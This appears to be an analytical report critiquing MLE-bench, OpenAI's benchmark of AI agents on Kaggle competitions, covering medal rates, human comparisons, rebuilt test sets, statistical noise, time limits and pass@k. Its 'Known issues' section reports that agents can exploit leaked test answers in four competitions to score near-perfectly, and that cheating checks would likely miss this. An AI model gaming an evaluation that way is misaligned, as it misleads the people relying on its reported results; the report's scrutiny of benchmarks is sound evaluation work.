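| No valid submission | 0 | 17.2 |

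The agent won silver and bronze slightly less often than a random team in such a field would. Its advantage is entirely in gold, which it won about 13 times as often. That ratio would be lower in smaller fields, since 10% of teams win gold when fewer than 100 compete. But a random team's chance of gold averages under 4% across the 17 Low competitions whose field sizes are known or partly known, so the agent's 9.4% gold rate is very likely well above chance across the full set too.

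But o1-preview beat the median in only 29.4% of attempts, while a random team does so about half the time. Excluding its invalid submissions raises this to 35.5%. So it did worse than a typical entrant on most problems and better than nearly all entrants on a few.

People's medals are distributed quite differently from o1-preview's, which are 56% gold, 24% silver and 20% bronze. One of the nine people with more than 75 competition medals, lucamassaron, lists 5 golds, 38 silvers and 46 bronzes on his page *Kaggle Achievements*, or 6% gold, 43% silver and 52% bronze. Those are almost exactly the proportions Kaggle awards in a field of 2,000, where it gives 14 golds, 86 silvers and 100 bronzes (7%, 43% and 50%).

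Crowded leaderboards and small fields probably account for part of this surplus of golds. Another likely reason is that some problems now have a standard solution. Entrants in 2013 or 2016 had to invent or assemble methods that a 2024 model can write in a few lines. The agent wins gold rather than bronze or silver when the standard method is far better than anything those entrants had. Chan and colleagues observed that agents score well when well-known approaches work, but struggle to debug their code and recover from mistakes. When a problem needs something other than the standard method, the agent has no reliable way of working towards it and often finishes behind people who made little effort.

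This matters when using the 16.9% as a measure of general skill. A human team with a 17% medal rate would normally have many finishes just outside the medals, and a little more experience might turn some of them into bronzes. The agent has few such near misses, so a better agent could not raise the medal rate much without succeeding on problems where o1-preview finished in the bottom half or submitted nothing usable.

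The uneven results also make the agent risky to rely on. On one of these 75 competitions chosen at random, it would have about a one in eleven chance of a gold-level result and a 70% chance of producing either nothing or something no better than the median entry. It could still be useful to someone who can check the result and hand the task to a person when the agent fails.

### Nine people with 75 medals

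Chan and colleagues compare MLE-bench with human achievement in two ways. The first is that only nine people have won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. That is equivalent to scoring 100% on MLE-bench, so it shouldn't be read as a comparison with o1-preview's 16.9%. o1-preview won 12 or 13 medals in an average run and should be compared with people who have won that many, of whom there must be far more than nine.

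Even as a description of a 100% score, the comparison confuses the number of medals the nine people have won with the share of attempts that earn a medal, which is what MLE-bench measures. Someone who wins a medal in every third competition needs 225 competitions to reach 75 medals, and would score about 33% on a benchmark that counted every attempt. Chan and colleagues don't say how many competitions the nine entered. It seems unlikely that any of them won a medal every time, so a score of 100% would probably exceed even their medal rates. Those rates would be a more useful yardstick, and it should be possible to calculate them from Meta Kaggle's records.

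### Five golds and the Grandmaster title

The second comparison is closer to the agent's results. It sets o1-preview's average of seven golds against the five that a Kaggle Competitions Grandmaster needs. According to an NVIDIA profile of one of its engineers, who took four years to earn his five golds, only 300 of Kaggle's 19 million users are grandmasters.

When OpenAI made the comparison, the Grandmaster title required five gold medals, at least one of them won without teammates. Dieters Blog (2022), written by a Grandmaster, calls the solo gold the last and most difficult requirement, because most of the other competitors work in small teams. It is no obstacle for an agent that always works without human help, so leaving it out doesn't make OpenAI's comparison unfair.

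The golds are the weaker part of the comparison. Of OpenAI's caveats about them, the agents' newer technology seems the most serious. A Grandmaster wins golds against people who can use the same tools, but the agent attempted many of the 75 competitions years later, with methods the original entrants didn't have.

Field size also affects how many golds a team would win by chance. In 75 attempts, a random team would win about half a gold if every field had 2,000 teams, but about seven if every field had fewer than 100. The real mix is far from the second case, so o1-preview's seven golds reflect more than chance, but they can't all match the kind of result that earns the title on Kaggle.

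The record of lucamassaron shows why gold counts are a misleading way to compare the agent with human entrants. He is a Grandmaster with 89 medals, won in more competitions than MLE-bench contains, but only five are gold, two fewer than o1-preview earned in an average run. A ranking by golds would put the agent ahead of him, but he is clearly the better Kaggle competitor, since the agent failed to beat the median entrant in 70% of its attempts.

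Like OpenAI, Huawei researchers have used Kaggle's ranks to describe an AI agent's performance. They first described their Agent K as reaching Grandmaster level, but the later version by Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues (2024), *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance*, places it just above the median Kaggle Master in their sample. Agent K achieved nine gold-level results in 81 tasks, but only four of the nine were in competitions that awarded prizes.

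## Are the agent's scores comparable with scores on Kaggle's own test sets?

In 71 of the 75 competitions, the AI agents and the human entrants were scored on different test sets. Kaggle usually keeps the answers to its test data secret, so OpenAI held back part of the public training data and tested the agents on that. It then compared the agents' scores with medal cut-offs based on human scores on Kaggle's hidden test set.

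Chan and colleagues usually held back 10% of the training data as a test set, but made exceptions. The contest to predict New York taxi fares has 55 million training examples, so they held back only 9,914, the size of Kaggle's own test set. In a contest to predict what H&M's customers would buy next, they held back the last seven days of sales, because Kaggle's test set covered the week after the training data. They kept the original test data for four competitions (the insults competition, two on toxic comments and one on labelling sounds) because the answers had since become public.

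Rebuilding the test set also leaves the agent with less training data than the humans had. It usually has 90% of their examples, but sometimes much less. In a whale-call contest it has two days of recordings instead of four, and in a kidney-tissue contest it has five images instead of eight. This makes the agent's task harder, so not all the changes favour it.

### What OpenAI checked

Chan and colleagues expect the agents' scores to be comparable with human ones, especially on average, for two reasons. When they rebuilt a test set, they checked that Kaggle's sample submission scored about the same on the new set as on the old one. They also confirmed that "sample and gold submissions" gave results consistent with the human leaderboard.

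The check with sample submissions is weak because a sample submission often has the same guess for every case. If the contest uses AUC, such a file scores 0.5 on any test set, however easy or hard. With other metrics, its score can change with the mix of answers, such as a higher share of positive cases, but not with how easy the cases are to predict.

The gold submissions could be a much better check, but Chan and colleagues don't explain what they were. If they were winning entries rerun on the new data, they would show directly whether a gold-medal method still earns gold. If they were the correct answers, they would show only that the grading code works.

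### Familiar speakers and patients

A rebuilt test set can be too easy when Kaggle's test data differed from its training data. Suppose Kaggle tests models that recognise spoken commands on people whose voices are not in the training data. If OpenAI splits the training recordings at random, the same people appear in both the new training set and the new test set. A model can then do well by fitting to their particular voices, which would not have helped the human entrants on Kaggle's test.

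OpenAI's rule that training and test data must share a distribution should limit the problem. OpenAI also split some datasets carefully. In a lung-disease contest, it put all of each patient's data in either the training set or the test set. In a contest on scans of the digestive tract, it copied Kaggle's arrangement, in which some patients appear only in the test set and others appear in both sets.

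But the spoken-commands example is real, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its split for the TensorFlow speech recognition contest doesn't keep the test speakers out of the training data. A contest on harmful brain activity may have a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI's code splits that contest's data by recording, which keeps pieces of one recording together, but a patient with several recordings could still appear in both the training and test sets.

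Finding out how many of the 71 rebuilt test sets are too easy for this reason would require reviewing each contest. The problem is most likely where many examples come from the same person, place or device, and least likely where examples are independent, as in the Tabular Playground contests.

### Small test sets

Holding back 10% of a small dataset leaves very little to test on. These are some of the smallest rebuilt test sets, with sizes calculated from the splits that Chan and colleagues describe.

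| Competition | Kaggle's test set | Rebuilt test set |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ink in the Vesuvius scrolls | 2 samples | 1 sample |
| Kidney tissue | about 10 images | 3 images |
| Smartphone location | 41 days | 5 days |
| Progression of lung disease | about 170 patients | about 18 patients |
| Cleaning up scanned documents | 72 images | about 29 images |
| Brain tumours | about 87 cases | about 59 cases |
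| Birdsong | 323 recordings | about 64 recordings |
| Identifying leaves | 594 leaves | 99 leaves |

A score from a small test set depends heavily on which cases are in it. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the error requires four times as many cases. Three kidney images contain a great many pixels, but pixels from the same image tend to be easy or hard together, so one unusual image can shift the overall score.

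Whether the random error matters depends on how far apart the medal cut-offs are. *MLZero* (2025), which presents another machine-learning agent, lists them for many of the Low competitions. In the birdsong contest, bronze requires an AUC of 0.8737 and the human median is 0.8657. This gap of 0.008 is very likely smaller than the random error on 64 recordings, so luck could easily turn a median entry into a bronze one. In a contest to detect cancer in tissue images, the gap between bronze and gold is similar, at 0.0097, but the rebuilt test set has about 46,000 images, so the random error is under 0.001 if the images are independent.

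Running the agent 16 times doesn't remove this kind of error. Every run is scored on the same 64 recordings, so if they happen to suit the agent's usual method, they suit it every time. The ± 1.1 that OpenAI attached to its 16.9% therefore doesn't include this error.

The two smallest test sets can have had little effect on the 2024 result, because both come from segmentation contests, which involve marking out regions of an image. o1-preview won no medals in image segmentation and won them in only 2.8% of attempts in 3D segmentation.

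### The brain-tumour contest

Luck can make a large difference to results, as the brain-tumour contest shows. Entrants had to predict from MRI scans whether a tumour carries a genetic marker called MGMT methylation, and Kaggle scored them by AUC. The scans give only weak evidence of the marker. Mohamed, Rabea and colleagues (2024) tried several kinds of image model, and the best two scored AUCs of 0.60 and 0.62 on their test data, where guessing would average 0.5.

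OpenAI's rebuilt test set has about 59 of the 585 training cases. For a model that guesses at random, the standard error of the AUC depends only on the number of cases with the marker (m) and without it (n):

standard error = √((m + n + 1) / (12 × m × n))

If the 59 cases split almost evenly, into 30 and 29, the standard error is √(60 / 10,440), or about 0.076. A model with a true AUC of 0.60 has nearly the same error, so it could score anywhere between about 0.45 and 0.75.

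The medal cut-offs lie well inside that range. Albumentations' *RSNA-MICCAI Brain Tumor Radiogenomic Classification*, a page about the contest, lists 1,555 teams, which puts gold at 13th place, silver at 77th and bronze at 155th. *Praxist* (2026) doesn't list the scores at those places, but it reports that one agent on MLE-bench won no medal with an AUC of 0.5341 and another won gold with 0.6588. All three cut-offs therefore fall between those two scores, which are 0.125 apart, less than two standard errors.

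By this estimate, pure guessing would have about a 2% chance of winning gold on the rebuilt test set if the gold cut-off is at the very top of the band, and about a 9% chance if it is near 0.60, which is plausible given how Mohamed and colleagues' models did. On Kaggle, fewer than 1% of teams won gold.

Some comparisons between agents are also doubtful by the same arithmetic. *Praxist* counts this contest among its clearest gains, because its own agent won gold there while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, won nothing. The two scores differ by 0.125, and the standard error of that difference would be about 0.106 if their errors were independent. The errors are probably related, since both agents faced the same cases, but the gap could still be mostly luck.

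The human scores were noisy too. Chan and colleagues put Kaggle's test set at about 87 cases, although that may be only the part that entrants could see. The organisers' paper, *The RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI BraTS 2021 Benchmark on Brain Tumor Segmentation and Radiogenomic Classification* (2021), describes a separate validation set and a final test set. With more than 1,500 teams and a weak signal, some of the top teams were surely lucky. Their luck raised the cut-offs above what their methods would usually score, so an agent with equally good methods would also need luck to reach them.

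One contest can change the overall medal rate by at most 1.3 percentage points, and most of the 75 have much larger test sets. Noise can also hurt the agent, because an unlucky set of cases can make it miss a medal it would have won on Kaggle. Noise helps most where the agent would normally miss the medals and the cut-offs are within a standard error or two. OpenAI's claim that scores are comparable "on average" is therefore more believable than the same claim would be about any particular competition.

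### The same agents on Kaggle

Kaggle still accepts late submissions to many old competitions and scores them on its own hidden test set, so researchers can check an agent's medals directly. Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025) did this for several agents in *KompeteAI*. They selected the 15 of the 22 Low competitions that still take submissions and have less than 1 GB of data. OpenAI had rebuilt the test set for 14 of the 15.

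They tested AIDE and three newer scaffolds called R&D-Agent, ML-Master and MLE-STAR. They say their benchmark allows six hours per attempt on a machine with 12 virtual CPUs, 64 GB of memory and one A100 GPU. For this check they ran each system once and applied Kaggle's medal rules. The last column shows the percentage of competitions in which a system won a medal on both leaderboards, with the matching number of competitions out of 15 in brackets.

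| Scaffold and model | Medals on MLE-bench (%) | Medals on Kaggle (%) | Medals on both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 20 (3) | 7 (1) | 0 (0) |
| R&D-Agent, o1-preview | 27 (4) | 13 (2) | 7 (1) |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 (2) | 7 (1) | 0 (0) |
| R&D-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 (2) | 7 (1) | 0 (0) |
| ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1 | 27 (4) | 13 (2) | 7 (1) |
| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 (3) | 13 (2) | 7 (1) |

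Every system did worse on Kaggle. Kulibaba and colleagues conclude that MLE-bench inflates medal rates and is unreliable as a guide to real results.

These percentages are based on very few medals. OpenAI's combination of AIDE and o1-preview won three on MLE-bench and one on Kaggle, in a different competition, which is far too few to establish a difference between the two sets of scores.

In total, the six systems won 18 medals on MLE-bench and nine on Kaggle, with only three won on both. That leaves 15 won only on MLE-bench and six won only on Kaggle. If both kinds of mismatch were equally likely, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because the six systems were scored on the same 15 rebuilt test sets, and several of them could win medals on a single test set that was too easy.

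The lack of overlap is harder to interpret. If the rebuilt test sets were simply too easy, a system good enough to win a medal on Kaggle should usually win one on MLE-bench too, but in six of nine cases it didn't. Random error in the test sets could explain this, and so could variation between runs, because agents often write quite different programs each time. Kulibaba and colleagues don't say whether they scored the same program on both test sets or ran each system again for the second. If the runs were separate, much of the mismatch may have nothing to do with the test data.

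They also had a reason to find fault with MLE-bench, because they propose a replacement, Kompete-bench, and use this result to justify it. Their own agent, KompeteAI, is missing from the comparison, even though they advertise its MLE-bench score as the best among the systems they compare. The paper also shows signs of carelessness elsewhere. It dates the 15 competitions to 2014–2017, although five have a year outside that range in their names. It also reports that AIDE beat 32.5% of human entrants on average across the 15, but its figures for the individual competitions average 25.9%.

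On Kaggle's own test set for the leaf contest, the five agents in the paper beat between 24% and 54% of human entrants on average. On MLE-bench's rebuilt test set, the six versions of AIDE that Ko and colleagues tested averaged between the 18th and 48th percentiles. The comparison is rough because the agents and models differ, but it shows no sign that the rebuilt test set is easier.

If the halving were real but applied only to the Low competitions, o1-preview would lose about 3.8 of its 12.7 medals in an average run, and its overall rate would fall from 16.9% to about 12%. If it applied to all 75 competitions, the rate would fall to about 8.5%, but that estimate is weakly supported because the experiment didn't include the Medium or High competitions.

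A larger version of the experiment could settle the matter by training each program once, scoring it on both test sets, and repeating this over many runs, so that differences between runs would no longer obscure the comparison. Rerunning old medal-winning solutions on the rebuilt test sets would be even more direct, because it would show what human medallists would have scored on the agent's test.

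### Known issues

OpenAI keeps a public list of faults in MLE-bench. The list covers 11 of the 75 competitions. Three are listed only because their leaderboards are crowded, and the other eight have faults in the data or in how OpenAI prepared it.

| Competition | Fault | Likely effect on an agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | The same speakers appear in training and test data, and the test set has answers outside the intended range | Mixed |
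| Magnetic interactions in molecules | One of the structure files omits the test molecules | Lower |
| Catheters in chest X-rays | The sample submission lacks some columns | Lower |
| Neutrinos in Antarctic ice | File checksums don't match | Unclear |
| Gesture recognition | Supplied files reveal test answers | Higher |
| Smartphone location | Supplied files reveal test answers | Higher |
| Kidney tissue | Supplied files reveal test answers | Higher |
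| Requests for free pizza | Supplied data reveal test answers | Higher |

Some of the faults help the agent, and others can hurt it. In the molecule contest, human entrants had a single table with the structure of every test molecule, but an agent that relies on that table will find the test molecules missing. In the X-ray contest, an agent that copies the faulty sample submission may produce an incomplete file. In the speech contest, familiar voices make the test easier, but an agent that follows the instructions will probably get the extra answers wrong.

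The four leaks are more serious, because an agent could use them to get a perfect or nearly perfect score without any skill at the task. They probably existed when OpenAI ran its 2024 experiment, since they are in the data it prepared or took from Kaggle. OpenAI's automated check for cheating would probably have missed an agent that used them. The check covered hand-written predictions, calls to other language models and unauthorised access to data, but the agent had permission to read the files containing the leaks.

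The 2024 results limit how much the leaks can have affected the agent's medal rate. The kidney contest can have contributed almost nothing, given o1-preview's record in segmentation. Gesture recognition presumably counts as video classification or as a multimodal task, and o1-preview won no medals in either category. If the agent never won a medal in the other two, the smartphone and pizza contests, dropping all four would raise its medal rate to 12.7 / 71, or 17.9%. If it won a medal in both every time, dropping all four would lower the rate to 10.7 / 71, or 15.1%.

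There is some evidence that agents tend to overlook the pizza leak. In Kulibaba and colleagues' runs on Kaggle, five agents beat between 47% and 70% of the human entrants on average, short of the about 78% needed for bronze. If the leak is also in Kaggle's original data, an agent that used it would have finished near the top every time.

The human leaderboard suggests that the leak is in the original data. *MLZero* gives the cut-offs as 0.692 for bronze, 0.765 for silver and 0.979 for gold, and the median is 0.600. Such a large jump between silver and gold seems unlikely without the leak, so some human entrants probably found it too. The gold cut-off would then measure whether an entrant, human or agent, noticed the leak.

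Leaks matter more for later results, because newer agents explore their files more thoroughly and their developers can read about the faults. Since April 2025, OpenAI has marked entries in its results table if their developers report using leaked test answers. Two entries from February 2026 have the mark, with medal rates of 77.78% and 62.66%. The 2024 results predate the rule, so those agents may have used the leaks even though they have no mark.

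OpenAI has postponed the repairs because they would make new results incomparable with those already in the table. It plans to release them together as version 2, label the new scores separately, and has asked developers to keep including the faulty competitions until then. Version 2 was still planned when the newest entries in the table were from February 2026, and it does not seem to have appeared since. Ko and colleagues' results from October 2026 still include the pizza contest, which OpenAI recommends dropping.

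## How do the agent's 24 hours compare with what the human entrants had?

Entrants in a Kaggle competition usually have weeks or months, while OpenAI's agent had one day. The entrants could also submit trial predictions for scoring and read each other's code. But the agent had the tools of 2024, while the entrants had only those available when they competed.

Kaggle's contest to predict magnetic interactions in molecules, called champs-scalar-coupling, ran for 92 days, compared with the agent's 24 hours. The 92 days include the first and last days of the contest, which ran from 29 May to 28 August 2019, according to its organisers' paper, *A community-powered search of machine learning strategy space*.

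| | Human entrants, molecule contest | o1-preview in AIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 92 days | 24 hours |
| Working time | Not recorded | Up to 24 hours without a break |
| Hardware | Their own, or a free 16 GB P100 from Kaggle | One 24 GB A10, 36 virtual CPUs, 440 GB of memory |
| Team | Two to five people in each of the top five teams | One agent |
| Scored submissions | Up to 460 at Kaggle's usual limit, about 18 on average | None |
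| Other people's work | Public notebooks and a forum | Forbidden |
| Tools | Those of 2019 | Those of 2024 |

### Ninety-two days and one day

The agent and the human entrants differ much more in calendar time than in working time. The Kaggle Master's estimate of about 200 hours of work for a silver medal comes to roughly two hours a day over a contest of this length. Some entrants worked more than that. FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, ran its entry as a summer project from June to August.

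Calendar time is a better guide to the computing time entrants had than to the hours they worked, because models can train while people sleep. An entrant with one graphics processor (GPU) could have run it for 2,208 hours, compared with the agent's 24. OpenAI also set AIDE to stop any single script after nine hours, which ruled out the longest training runs.

The organisers recorded how quickly the leading score improved, and fitted a curve to it:

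score = 2.11 e^(−t/50) + 2.97 e^(−t/1.29) − 3.59

Here t is the number of days since the start, and the score is the natural logarithm of the typical error in hertz (Hz). On this curve, the leader's error was about 0.86 Hz after one day, 0.18 Hz after a week and 0.039 Hz at the end. In a field of about 2,700 teams, the leader's error was therefore 22 times as high after one day as at the end. The curve is approximate, especially for the first few days, but one day was clearly very little time for people starting from scratch on this problem.

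### Scores, notebooks and teammates

Entrants made 47,800 submissions in total, so few teams can have come near the maximum of 460 scored submissions. They probably learned little from the scores that they couldn't measure themselves. The data had no noise, and the top 37 places were the same on the public and private leaderboards. An agent could have estimated its score well by setting aside some of the 4.66 million training examples, as long as it kept each molecule's examples together. Leaderboard scores would matter more in contests with little data, where such estimates are less reliable.

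The leaderboard also shows entrants what scores are possible. In the blog post *Kaggle Molecular Competition* (2019), an entrant who finished in the top five says they checked the leaderboard first thing every morning, and that seeing others move ahead pushed them to try new things. The agent never learns how others did, so it can't tell how its score would rank.

Shared code may have been a bigger advantage. The organisers found that the best public notebook trailed the leader by about 1.5 points, with an error about 4.5 times as high. At the end of the contest, anyone could copy code about as accurate as the leader's had been after a week. The organisers suspected that many entries below about 200th place were variants of public notebooks, and the bronze cut-off fell at around 270th. To win bronze in this contest, an entrant may have needed to do little more than copy a good notebook and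 adjust it, which OpenAI's rules did not allow the agent to do.

Sharing on this scale is common. *Segmenting functional tissue units across human organs* reports 922 public notebooks, 224 forum posts and 943 comments from a three-month Kaggle contest in 2022 with 1,175 teams. That contest isn't in MLE-bench.

Teammates help too, partly because models that make different mistakes do better when combined. All the prizewinners in the molecule contest combined several models, and entrants could merge teams until a week before the end. The organisers later found that a weighted average of entries ranked seventh and below would have beaten the winner, although they used some of the test answers to choose the weights. But a large team wasn't essential for a medal. *Kaggle参加報告*, a slide deck by Fujikawa and Mochizuki about their 13th-place gold, credits Fujikawa with nearly all the implementation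 and Mochizuki with knowing a little chemistry.

### What more time and hardware did for GPT-4o

Chan and colleagues tested whether the agents would do better with more time. They gave GPT-4o in AIDE 100 hours per competition and raised the limit on scripts from 500 to 5,000. Its medal rate was 11.8%, compared with 8.7% in 24 hours. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added others slowly, though it sometimes lost one because AIDE chose the wrong script.

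The extra time yielded far fewer medals per GPU-hour. In the first 24 hours, GPT-4o won about 6.5 medals per run using 1,800 GPU-hours, or roughly 280 GPU-hours per medal. The next 76 hours used 5,700 GPU-hours and added about 2.3 medals, or roughly 2,500 GPU-hours per medal.

Chan and colleagues don't give an error margin for the 11.8%. If they used their standard three runs, the margin would be about two points, so luck could explain part of the gain. The slow rise within the long runs suggests some of the gain is real.

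They also varied the hardware, again with GPT-4o in AIDE:

| Hardware | Medal rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No GPU | 9.1 ± 1.0 |
| One A10 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
| Two A10s | 10.2 ± 2.0 |

The differences are within the margins of error. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the runs with two GPUs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. They also saw that agents rarely considered how long their code would take to run, even though the prompts stated the hardware and the time available.

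GPT-4o made poor use of the hardware in this experiment, but a more capable agent might benefit from it. The result without a GPU suggests that GPT-4o won most of its medals with models light enough to train on ordinary processors.

OpenAI didn't publish the same tests for o1-preview. If 100 hours had helped it as much as they helped GPT-4o, its medal rate would have risen from 16.9% to about 20% (the same gain in percentage points) or 23% (the same proportional gain). Switching to a different scaffold raised the rate by about as much without extra time. In the results table that Chan and colleagues maintain, o1-preview scores 22.4% with the R&D-Agent scaffold and 17.1% with AIDE, both in 24 hours.

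### Later agents and the 24-hour limit

OpenAI recommends 24 hours and one A10 GPU for new entries but doesn't require either. Of 26 entries in a 2026 copy of the table, 19 ran for 24 hours, six for 12 and one for 36. The 36-hour entry scored 34.2%, while one of the 12-hour entries scored 61.3%.

The agents' hardware varies more than their running time. Chen and colleagues list published agents that ran on anything from one V100 to two H100s, which are two generations newer. An agent called MARS scored 56.0% on one A100, and a version called MARS+ scored 62.7% on two H100s, with the same language model and the same 24 hours. The versions may differ in other ways, so hardware may not explain the whole gap. Single GPUs also differ widely. The developer warlockee (2026) submitted results for an agent that had 24 hours on one H100 with 80 GB of memory, more than three times as much as OpenAI's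 A10.

Two newer agents have results for the same system at two time limits, which allows a comparison with GPT-4o:

| Agent | Shorter run | Longer run | Gain per doubling of time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in AIDE | 8.7% in 24 hours | 11.8% in 100 hours | 1.5 |
| PiEvolve | 52.0% in 12 hours | 61.3% in 24 hours | 9.3 |
| Pro² Agent | 70.7% in 24 hours | 76.0% in 48 hours | 5.3 |

The newer agents gained more medals from each doubling. But relative to the medals each agent already had, the gain per doubling was about 16% for GPT-4o, 18% for PiEvolve and under 8% for Pro² Agent.

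Pro² Agent won four more medals in its longer run (three more bronzes and one more gold), but the gain could be partly luck because there was only one run at each time limit. Both runs beat the human median in 84% of competitions, which suggests that the extra day mainly helped with problems where the agent was already competitive.

Strong agents also win many of their medals early. On the 22 Low competitions, Chen and colleagues found that Pro² Agent's first complete solution, before any revision in response to a score, was good enough for a medal 57.6% of the time. After five solutions, the rate rose to 66.7%. MARS started at 28.8% and reached 39.4%.

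How long an agent keeps improving depends partly on how it searches. In *MLEvolve*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2026) tracked the share of human entrants that their agent beat over 12 hours on a selection of tasks. The share rose quickly, kept rising late in the run and ended at 98.2%, while a standard tree search levelled off much earlier, at about 70%. Across all 75 competitions, MLEvolve won medals in 65.3% with 12 hours on one H200. That is nearly four times o1-preview's medal rate in half the time, though MLEvolve used a newer language model and a much faster GPU.

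### The advantage of newer tools

But the agent could also draw on years of progress in machine learning that came after the older contests. The 2013 whale-call contest took place two years before the publication of ResNet, an image-recognition network that became a standard starting point and also works on sound recordings converted to images. BERT, which became a standard starting point for text, appeared in 2018. By 2024, a short script could load a trained copy of either.

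Even in the more recent molecule contest, an agent in 2024 could begin with ideas that took the human entrants weeks to find, if its model had learned them. The contest's results drew attention to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, as a way to predict molecular properties. The organisers published their account in 2021.

Chan and colleagues say they accounted for this advantage in their complexity ratings, which assume today's tools. The ratings show which problems are now easy, but they don't change the medal cut-offs. An agent with 2024 tools still only needs to match the scores that people achieved with the tools of 2013 or 2018.

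OpenAI also plotted the agents' medal rate in each competition against the competition's end date. The agents won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled in those that ended later. We would expect this if newer tools explained much of the agents' success, because people in recent competitions had nearly the same tools.

But Chan and colleagues point out that the recent competitions are often harder. None of the Low competitions, where o1-preview won about 60% of its medals, has a year later than 2022 in its name. The 2023 neutrino contest is rated Medium, and the 2023 Vesuvius scrolls contest is rated High. Outside the Low group, o1-preview won a medal in about one attempt in eleven, so it would win only about one medal per run across ten such competitions even if their dates made no difference. The models may also have seen more solutions to older contests during training,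 which would produce the same pattern.

Comparing old and new competitions with the same complexity rating would not fully separate these explanations. An old problem may be rated Low because modern tools have made it easy, so holding the rating constant would remove some of the effect we want to measure. Restricting the agent to software available when each competition ran would be a more direct test, although the model's training data would still cover later methods.

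### Does the time limit understate the agent?

The agent was fast, but "24 hours" leaves out much of the computing it used. One run of all 75 competitions took up to 1,800 GPU-hours, and o1-preview processed an average of 127.5 million tokens (pieces of text) of input and produced 15 million of output, or 1.7 million and 200,000 per competition. Since most attempts won nothing, the agent used about 140 GPU-hours, 10 million tokens of input and 1.2 million of output for each medal. These figures can't be converted into human working hours.

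The time limit probably made o1-preview look somewhat weaker than it was. Judging by GPT-4o's longer run, another 76 hours might have added three to six percentage points to o1-preview's medal rate. The ban on using other people's notebooks may have lowered that rate more, at least in competitions where entrants could reach bronze with shared code.

Newer tools raised the agent's figure, and could easily have offset the effect of the time limit. A three-point gain from more time would be about 2.3 medals per run, and o1-preview won about 7.5 in the Low group alone. If it owed a third of those to tools that the original entrants lacked, the two effects would roughly balance. That seems a modest assumption for contests that go back to 2013, so the time limit is not a good reason to treat 16.9% as an underestimate of the agent's skill relative to the entrants'.

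## What do repeated attempts and test-set feedback do to the medal rate?

The 16.9% medal rate is for o1-preview with one attempt per competition. With eight attempts, the rate about doubles, to 34.1%. Chan and colleagues found a similar rise for GPT-4o, from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six, which is about the same as o1-preview's rate with one.

This measure, called pass@k, is the share of competitions in which at least one of k attempts earns a medal. It differs from what a Kaggle leaderboard measures because it relies on knowing which attempt succeeded.

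### How pass@k works

The obvious way to measure pass@8 is to run the agent eight times and see whether any run wins a medal, but the answer would depend on which eight runs happened to come first. With 16 runs in hand, Chan and colleagues could average over every possible set of eight. If an agent has made n runs at a competition and c of them won a medal, the formula is:

pass@k = average over competitions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

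C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that k runs picked at random contain no medal.

Suppose an agent wins a medal in 2 of its 16 runs at a competition. Its pass@1 is 2/16, or 12.5%. There are 12,870 ways to pick eight of the 16 runs, and 3,003 of them miss both winners, so its pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or 76.7%. (Treating 12.5% as the exact chance of success per run would give 1 − 0.875⁸, or 65.6%. Estimates made that way come out too low on average.)

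| Medals in 16 runs | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 76.7 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 96.2 |
| 8 | 50.0 | 99.99 |
| 16 | 100 | 100 |

Using pass@8 instead of the ordinary medal rate raises the score most in competitions where the agent rarely wins a medal. One medal in 16 runs counts as one sixteenth of a competition in the ordinary medal rate but as half a competition in pass@8. A competition where the agent wins a medal in every run counts the same in both.

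Chan and colleagues report pass@k only for k up to half the number of runs, which is eight for o1-preview and 18 for GPT-4o. For larger k, the possible sets of runs overlap heavily, and at k = 16 there is only one set of o1-preview runs to average over.

### At least 35 competitions without a medal

If o1-preview had an equal chance of winning a medal in every competition, its pass@8 would be 77%. Its actual pass@8 is far lower, so its medals must have come from a minority of the competitions. The formula can give a closer estimate of that minority's size.

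The 16 runs produced about 200 medals. One mix that fits both published figures is 11 competitions that the agent won every time and 29 that it won exactly once. That makes 205 medals and a pass@8 of 25.5/75, or 34.0%. The medals can't be spread over noticeably more competitions and still fit both figures, so o1-preview won a medal in at most about 40 of the 75. At the other extreme, it could have won medals in about half of its runs in each of 26 competitions and none elsewhere.

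So at least 35 competitions yielded no medal in 16 attempts. In the 26 to 40 with at least one medal, the agent's average medal rate was somewhere between about 32% and 49% per run, compared with 16.9% across all competitions.

Winning medals in more competitions through extra attempts also took a lot of compute. Going from one run to eight would raise the number of competitions with a medal from about 12.7 to 25.6 and take up to 12,600 more GPU-hours, or nearly 1,000 for each additional competition.

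Huawei's ScienceFlow, a later agent, varies much less from run to run. It averaged 70.22% over three runs and won a medal in at least one of them in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72%. Three attempts therefore raised its medal rate by less than two points over a single attempt, while the published figures imply a gain of about five points or more for o1-preview. ScienceFlow's error margin is consistent with runs of 51, 53 and 54 medals. If those were the counts, its best run won a medal in every competition where any run did. Mistaking the 72% for a medal rate per run would be a small error, but the same mistake would double o1-preview's figure.

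### Choosing before the results are known

A Kaggle team can submit dozens of files, but usually only two count towards its final rank. The team can choose them before the deadline; otherwise, Kaggle takes those with the best public scores. The better of the two on the private leaderboard decides the team's rank. Many teams must have submitted a file that would have won a medal but chosen others, and the archived leaderboards don't count the unchosen files.

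A pass@8 figure counts a competition as a win if any of the agent's eight files clears the bronze cut-off when OpenAI grades them all on the hidden test set. An entrant with eight files and no private scores could not be sure which to nominate. A comparable figure for the agent would count only one or two of the eight files, chosen using its own estimates. That figure would very likely fall between 16.9% and 34.1%, and the better the agent can judge its own work, the closer it would be to 34.1%.

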